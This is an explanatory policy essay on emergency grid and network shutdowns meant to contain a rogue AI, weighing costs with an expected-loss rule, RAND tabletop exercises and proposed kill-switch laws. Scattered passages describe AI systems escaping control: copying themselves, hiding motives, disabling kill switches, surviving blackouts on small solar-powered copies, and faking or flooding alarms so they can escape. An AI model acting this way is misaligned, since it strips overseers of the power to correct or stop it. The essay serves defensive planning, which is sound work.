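Denkenberger argues that people could feed everyone even after a permanent loss of industry if they prepared, for example by planning to farm with hand tools and animals, running trucks on gas made from wood, and keeping shortwave radios to coordinate. Few places have made such preparations. A shutdown meant to stop an AI would be shorter, but it could still do lasting harm if it fell during planting or harvest.

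Some advocates of protecting the American grid claim that losing it would kill up to 90 percent of Americans within a year. At a 2008 hearing, a congressman mentioned a novel with a death toll of that size. William Graham, who chaired the congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, replied that the figure was in the correct range. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time, but he cited no model.

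The United States grows far more food than Graham's argument suggests. Feeding 330 million people 2,100 calories a day takes about 70 million tonnes of grain a year, and American farmers grow more than 400 million, most of it for animals, fuel and export. Even after a 75 percent fall, about 100 million tonnes would remain. But most Americans live in or near cities, far from the grain, and would need water within days. The number of deaths would depend mainly on whether people could keep some trains, trucks and water pumps running. Tens of millions could die if they failed, but a death rate of 90 percent looks much too high if they succeeded or if other countries sent help.

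### Why a dead grid restarts slowly

Most large power plants need electricity to start, because pumps, fans and control systems have to run before the plant produces anything. Restarting the grid after a total blackout is called a black start. Operators begin with the few plants that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric dams and some gas turbines started by diesel engines or batteries. They send that power down a line to the next plant, start it, and repeat.

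At each step, operators have to match the power the plants produce to the power customers use. If they reconnect too many homes at once, the generators slow down and may trip off. Reconnected homes draw more power than usual at first because their refrigerators and heaters all switch on together. If operators reconnect too few homes, voltage on the long, lightly used lines can rise high enough to trip equipment. Parts of the grid come back as separate islands, and engineers must match their frequencies before joining them. In Venezuela in March 2019, the national grid collapsed again two days into its recovery.

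Spain's restart went well. Operators could draw on dams and on power from France and Morocco. Some areas in the north and in Andalusia had electricity by about 5 p.m. on the day of the blackout. By 10:55 p.m., 55 percent of the national supply was back, according to *Blackout in Spain*, and by 7 the next morning operators were meeting about 99 percent of demand. If France and Morocco had also lost power, Spain would have had to restart its grid using only its own dams and turbines.

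The longer a grid is down, the harder it is to restart. The batteries that operate switches in substations last from several hours to about a day, and after that crews have to bring generators. Engineers need phones to coordinate, but phone networks need power. Gas plants need pipelines, and many pipelines use electric compressors. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that 9 of the 13 generators that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was counting on to restart the grid after a total blackout had trouble at some point during the 2021 freeze.

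A planned shutdown could avoid some of this. Operators could leave a few plants running at low output, keep the substations' batteries charged and bring the grid down in an order that made it easy to rebuild. It would also spare equipment such as large transformers, which are made to order and can take two years or more to replace. But an AI might have broken into the computers that control the grid, so engineers would have to check them before using them for a restart.

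### Who could hold out longer

Shutting off a region's grid would leave both its people and the AI's computers dependent on limited reserves. The reserves listed below are typical figures, mostly from Petermann and colleagues' German study, and some sites have much more or much less.

| What needs power | How long its reserve lasts |
|---|---|
| Mobile masts | Usually a few hours |
| Water and sewage works | A few hours |
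| Livestock ventilation | About a day |
| Food warehouses | Rarely more than 2 days |
| German federal government networks | 2 to 3 days |
| Hospitals | Often 1 to 4 days |
| Data centers | Often 1 to 3 days |

Some operators have improved their reserves since 2011. California now requires phone companies to provide 72 hours of backup in areas at high risk of fire. American hospitals must plan for 96 hours without outside help, though they do not have to store enough fuel to last that long. Even so, a blacked-out city would begin to lose water and phones while the AI's generators still had fuel.

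After the first day or two, people could gain the advantage by withholding diesel from data centers and sending it to hospitals and waterworks. A 100-megawatt data center burns 7,000 gallons in an hour, enough to run a hospital using 2 megawatts for 50 hours. Officials would need working radios and a list of who gets fuel first, and police would have to guard the trucks.

A long blackout would not stop small copies. A home battery that stores 13.5 kilowatt-hours could run an eight-chip server for about 80 minutes, but it could run a laptop using 50 watts for 11 days. With rooftop solar panels, the laptop could run indefinitely. A small model on the laptop would be slow and, if the networks were down, cut off from other copies. Larger models could stay on disk until the power returned, but people in the same city could not last through a blackout of several weeks.

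Petermann and colleagues suggest ways to help people cope with a blackout for longer. Towns could set up local grids that run without the main grid, using generators or renewable sources to supply waterworks, hospitals and other key sites. Retailers could equip one food shop for every 10,000 residents to stay open. Both measures would help in any blackout. A local grid with solar panels or a dam could keep running after the first few days, when stored diesel runs out. Officials would have to make sure nobody connected a server room to it, so that the AI could not use its power.

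### Whether an AI needs people to survive

Over years rather than weeks, an AI may depend on people more than the reserves suggest. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts published an argument that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and make and replace the parts that break. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a global supply chain, much of which relies on skills that engineers learn from one another on the job.

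The post answers several objections. An AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but it would be risking its future on untested skills. If it tested them by running a chip factory or a power grid, people would be much more likely to notice than if it only hid its intentions. It might force or persuade the people it needed to keep working, but it would have to do this with a large number of people in many countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but it would also have less reason to seek power by killing people.

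The group also published the post on the online forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), and readers there raised a stronger objection. Some argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once would probably already have made itself independent of people, and would foresee the problem. Others suggested that it might find a simpler way to make computers, build enough automated industry to give itself years to learn repairs, or keep some people alive to do the work. One worried about a less capable AI that seized computers and power without thinking ahead, did enormous damage, and then failed because nobody was available to maintain it.

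The argument is good evidence against a sudden extinction caused by an AI like today's, but much weaker evidence against lesser harms. An AI could kill millions of people and still have enough technicians left to run the plants. Its dependence on workers also gives people little leverage during a shutdown, because losing them would affect the AI over months or years, while dialysis patients can survive only days without treatment.

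Several developments would end a rogue AI's dependence on people. Robots that could repair turbines and power lines would replace plant workers, and automated mines and factories would replace the people who make parts. An AI that needed only a few computers could run on solar panels, which last for decades, and replace worn-out chips from the millions already made. Until robots could reliably swap the chips and repair the electronics that connect the panels, even this AI would need some people, though perhaps only a few who did not know what they were maintaining.

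## Deciding when a shutdown is worth its cost

Officials weighing a shutdown would be comparing a harm they were sure of with one that might never come. A common way to compare the two is by expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a shutdown is worth its cost if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

- *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, meaning that an AI really is out of control and threatens a catastrophe.
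- *q* is how far the shutdown lowers the probability of catastrophe if the alarm is true. If it lowers it from 50 percent to 40 percent, *q* is 0.1.
- *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- *C* is the harm that the shutdown itself causes.

*L* and *C* have to be in the same unit. Deaths are the simplest, though they leave out injuries, lost income and disorder.

Suppose that a national shutdown would kill 100,000 people and that the catastrophe would kill 1 billion. Both numbers are invented, but the first is not absurd for the United States. If the whole country suffered the death rate of the 2021 Texas blackout, about 8,000 people would die, and at Puerto Rico's rate after Hurricane Maria about 300,000 would. Dividing *C* by *q* × *L* gives the lowest *p* at which the shutdown is worth its cost:

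| *q* | Lowest *p* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 100% |

The share of the risk that a shutdown would remove, *q*, matters as much as the probability that the threat is real, *p*, though public argument about rogue AI is mostly about *p*. Even if officials were certain of the threat, they would be wrong to order a shutdown that removed less than one ten-thousandth of the risk. If the shutdown crippled the people hunting for the AI's copies, *q* could be zero or negative, and then no *p* would be high enough to justify it. Vermeer's doubts about worldwide measures are largely about *q*.

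The rule as written compares a shutdown with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. Suppose that isolating a few data centers would kill 10 people and give a *q* of 0.05, while a national shutdown would kill 100,000 and give a *q* of 0.06. Compared with doing nothing, the national shutdown is worth the deaths once *p* reaches about 0.17 percent. But isolating the data centers provides most of the same benefit. The national shutdown adds only 0.01 to *q*, so it is worth the extra deaths only if *p* is above about 1 percent.

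### Very large losses

If *L* is large enough, almost any alarm justifies a shutdown. Some philosophers would include in *L* the people who will never be born if humanity dies out. If there are 10 million billion of them, then with a *q* of 0.1 and the same *C*, officials should act on a probability of one in ten billion. Critics call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary robber who has no weapon but promises his victim a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing over a wallet.

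Nobody can distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one in a million, so no evidence can support a decision that depends on the difference. The same enormous *L* also applies to disasters the shutdown might cause, such as a nuclear war or a society too weak to resist the next AI. A shutdown that made extinction even slightly more likely in these ways would fail the test. Someone who cares about future people can fairly reply that this is a reason to estimate both risks carefully, not to leave those people out of the calculation.

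Gruetzemacher would require very high confidence before anyone closes critical infrastructure. That looks far too strict beside a threshold of 0.1 percent, but the two are compatible if he expects *q* to be small or distrusts the estimates. Even a correct rule can do great damage when the estimates come from frightened people.

### False alarms

At a threshold of 0.1 percent, 999 of every 1,000 shutdowns would be responses to false alarms. The 1,000 shutdowns would kill 100 million people, and the one made in response to a true alarm would save 100 million on average. Deaths and lives saved are equal, as they should be at the threshold, but no public would tolerate that many false alarms. After one or two, people and companies would be slower to obey, which would lower *q* for the next shutdown.

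After an alarm, *p* depends on how rare real escapes are. Suppose that one suspicious incident in 100,000 is a real escape, and that a test catches 99 percent of real escapes but wrongly flags one ordinary incident in 1,000. Among 100,000 incidents, the test would flag about 100 ordinary ones along with the real one, so *p* after an alarm is only about 1 percent. If a second test with the same error rates also raises the alarm, *p* rises to about 91 percent, but only if the tests fail independently, which they don't if both read the same falsified logs.

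In September 1983, Soviet computers indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction.

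A shutdown can also be hard to judge afterward. In October 2019 the California utility PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses because it feared that strong winds would bring down its lines and start wildfires. Inspectors later found many places where the wind had damaged equipment, so the cut probably prevented some fires. Nobody could identify a specific one, though, whereas customers knew what food and medicine they had lost. A government that stopped a rogue AI in time would likewise know of deaths the shutdown had caused but be unable to show that it had prevented a catastrophe.

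### Waiting for better evidence

Investigation brings *p* closer to 0 or 1, but *q* falls while the AI spreads. Suppose that *p* is 1 percent, and that two days of work would settle whether the alarm is true but would halve *q* from 0.1 to 0.05. With the same *C* and *L* as before, an immediate shutdown saves an expected 1 million lives and causes 100,000 deaths, a net gain of 900,000 lives. If officials wait, they shut down only if the alarm turns out to be true. That gives a 1 percent chance of saving about 50 million people, or an expected net gain of about 499,000 lives, so in this case they should shut down immediately.

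If *p* is only 0.15 percent, acting at once saves an expected net 50,000 lives, while waiting saves about 75,000. The two choices are equal when *p* is about 0.2 percent, twice the threshold for acting when waiting is not an option. Real investigations are slower and less conclusive than the one in this example. OpenAI needed 11 days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But officials can take less disruptive steps while they wait, such as isolating the machines they suspect.

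### Deaths among people who had no say

The rule adds up deaths regardless of who dies. A wide shutdown would do the most harm to the very old, as Spain's blackout did, and to patients who need powered equipment and people too poor to keep supplies at home. If it reached other countries, it would kill people whose governments had never agreed to it.

Some people hold that a government may not knowingly cause the deaths of some citizens to lower a risk to others, even if doing so would save more lives overall. Inaction would also expose people to a danger they did not choose, though officials would not have caused that harm. Neither argument determines who should bear the harm. A government could at least debate its conditions for a shutdown in public beforehand and give the people most likely to die priority for generators and transport. China did neither for the farmers below the Yellow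 River dikes before breaching them in 1938 to slow the Japanese army.

### Alarms that an AI or an enemy causes

An AI better able than people to survive a shutdown might try to provoke one by staging a frightening attack or planting evidence that it had spread further than it had. It could also raise false alarms until officials stopped believing them, then escape. A hostile government could try the same tricks to make a rival cut off its own networks.

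Officials should therefore lower their estimate of *p* when an alarm would have been easy to fake, and ask who would gain from the response. They can also look for evidence that software cannot alter, such as a technician's reading of a power meter or a disk removed from a machine. These checks take time, and a rogue AI could exploit the delay too.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Officials may also disagree about what kind of threat they face. Smith and colleagues explored this in their four RAND exercises, in which players acted as the president's security advisers. They ran the scenario, Robot Insurgency, over two months starting in spring 2025, in two-hour sessions of 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other institutions.

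In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, the government had confirmed that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take control of factories, and they did not communicate with anyone.

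The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help in the same week. A single *p* doesn't capture this problem, because the right response to one culprit can make things worse if another is responsible.

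Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive and disruptive action.

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they doubted that the United States could do this widely. They asked which systems they could switch off separately, which infrastructure they should unplug first, and how this would affect the economy and the public. They were in effect asking for an estimate of *C*, which they did not have. In the second turn, they suggested counterattacks, from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought that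 an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

Players disagreed on two questions relevant to a shutdown. In every run, some argued that the country would need AI to defend itself, and a general halt to AI would prevent that use. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying potentially dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the response needed.

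The exercises are good evidence of what officials would ask for in such a crisis, but weak evidence of what would work, since the players faced no consequences and the designers had decided in advance that the AI was loose. No run tested how players would behave if they cut the networks and then learned that the culprit was a criminal gang.

### The bills before Congress

Most proposals in the United States concern a much narrower shutdown, in which a company stops its own AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. A company falls under it if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had happened outside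 testing:

- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

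The last two triggers require no harm, so the secretary could act early. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could require the company to suspend certain accounts, cut off all users, stop running the model or shut the system down. Under the bill, the secretary would also consider rules for milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving a service to an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a hospital that relies on the model.

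A company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users where it could. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to the secretary would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could not shut down a system themselves and would have no direct access to the company's servers.

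An order under the bill would do little in the Brown scenario. The mid-sized firm running the AI probably earns too little to be covered, and the developer does not control the copy. The bill gives nobody the power to cut off a data center's electricity or a region's internet. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because that attack began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

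On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the kill switch with the AI companies. On 16 September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, which any senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected and proposed a committee to study the risks, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. The Senate can still take up the bill in other ways.

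The FRONTIER Act, another House bill with sponsors from both parties, goes further in one respect. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing some new duties on AI developers.

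### California's proposal

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to study one (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order did not require a switch but asked for a report by 16 November (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

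The agencies' report recommended that the state be able to order a model halted immediately if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. The developer could ask a court to block the order, but the order would take effect in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift it when the danger passed, and investigate each case afterward, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. "Compelling evidence" implies a much higher *p* than the federal bill, which requires only that the secretary determine that an incident has happened.

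The panel also wanted developers to show that they could shut down their models, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would then learn of incidents sooner, but only if the company had noticed them. None of this is law, though legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January.

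### Older powers over communications

An American president who wanted a wider shutdown would probably use Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president close or take over wire communications after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. The president can do the same to radio transmitters after proclaiming only a national emergency or public peril. Congress wrote this section long before the internet existed, and no president has used it to shut the internet down. A rogue AI is not clearly a war, so a president might find it easier to claim power over mobile networks, which use radio, than over cables.

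In 2020 Paul and two Democratic senators introduced a bill to take these powers over the internet away from the president, but Congress did not pass it. Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill six years later fits the same distrust of emergency powers, although Kennedy's switch would be privately controlled.

The United States also has a procedure for cutting mobile service in a limited area. It was adopted after the London bombings of 2005, when officials closed mobile networks in some New York tunnels for fear that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. Under Standard Operating Procedure 303, state officials can ask a federal center to coordinate a cut, and the center checks that the request is genuine. The government has kept most of the procedure secret, which a federal appeals court allowed in 2015. Britain's Communications Act of 2003 lets a minister direct the telecom regulator to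 have a provider's service suspended or restricted for public safety or national security.

Governments may first use laws written for other purposes to order a shutdown. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The bill's supporters take this as a reason to write a law that sets out who can order a shutdown, on what grounds, and how the order can be appealed.

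### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters of the bill point out that no federal law requires a developer to be able to stop its own model. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters favored such a requirement. The poll question was about a guaranteed ability to shut down AI, so the result does not show that voters would accept losing their own electricity or internet. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust systems that someone can stop.

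Critics fear that a government would abuse the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the administration in office would decide when to use it. An administration could threaten a company it disliked with a shutdown, and the company would lose customers for weeks even if it won in court. The bill requires a report to Congress after each order but does not set an expiration date for orders. California's proposal is better on this point because it would make officials lift the order once the danger had passed.

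Others worry that a switch would give false assurance, because AI models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that developers have already caught models trying all three. This is a strong objection to relying on the switch alone, but a switch would still be useful against a model that has not yet escaped, because its developer can turn off the machines it runs on.

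Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that checks prescriptions, and warned that Congress could set AI back by decades if it acted before understanding it, according to Sabah's *ABD Senatosunda, "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısı talebi reddedildi*. The House bill's thresholds address part of his objection, because few companies earn $500 million from a model. They do not help a smaller business that builds its product on a large model and loses it overnight when the government shuts the model down.

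President Donald Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and argued that slowing down would help China. Someone who thinks *p* is tiny can still favor measures that would kill few people. If isolating a data center would kill 10 people and has a *q* of 0.1 against a billion deaths, it is justified if *p* is above one in ten million. A skeptic may also think *L* is small. If the worst a rogue AI could do is kill 1,000 people, the same measure is justified only if *p* is above 10 percent. A president who considers the threat a hoax is also unlikely to order a shutdown in time, even if the law allows it.

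### Preparing before an alarm

Preparation can raise *q*, lower *C*, or both. If it doubles *q* and halves *C*, the lowest *p* at which a shutdown makes sense falls to a quarter of what it was. With a lower threshold, more false alarms lead to a shutdown, but each does less harm.

Rehearsing narrow cuts would probably improve *q* the most. A data center's staff, its internet carriers, the utility and the police could practice disconnecting one building, with a judge's order drafted in advance and a list of whom to call at night. The drill would show how long the cut takes, which connection people forgot, and which other customers in the building would be harmed. Officials could then base *q* and *C* on the results instead of guesses. After the 2019 blackouts, PG&E installed more switches so it could cut off smaller sections of its network, and its later fire-prevention cuts were mostly smaller.

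To lower *C*, essential services need ways to work without the network or the grid. The RAND players asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised. Shops and banks can keep enough cash for a week. In 2024 the Swedish government sent households a booklet advising them to keep a battery-powered radio and enough water, food and heating for at least a week. Finland keeps national stocks of grain, fuel and medicine. These measures also help in storms and wars, so they are worth having even if *p* is very small. However, a backup may fail if nobody has used it for years, and it won't work during a network shutdown if it depends on the internet in a way nobody has noticed.

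Agreements between governments affect both quantities. If one country disconnects its data centers while others keep theirs running, it bears the full *C* for a small *q*, so each government may hope that the others will go first. The players in every RAND run wanted a back channel to China, set up before a crisis, so that the two governments would already understand the threat. The simplest part has a Cold War precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct line between their capitals in 1963, and in 1988 they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Governments could agree to give notice before cutting international links, to share the evidence for an alarm, and not to treat a sudden loss of traffic as an attack. Joint drills would test whether the officials named in the agreement could be reached.
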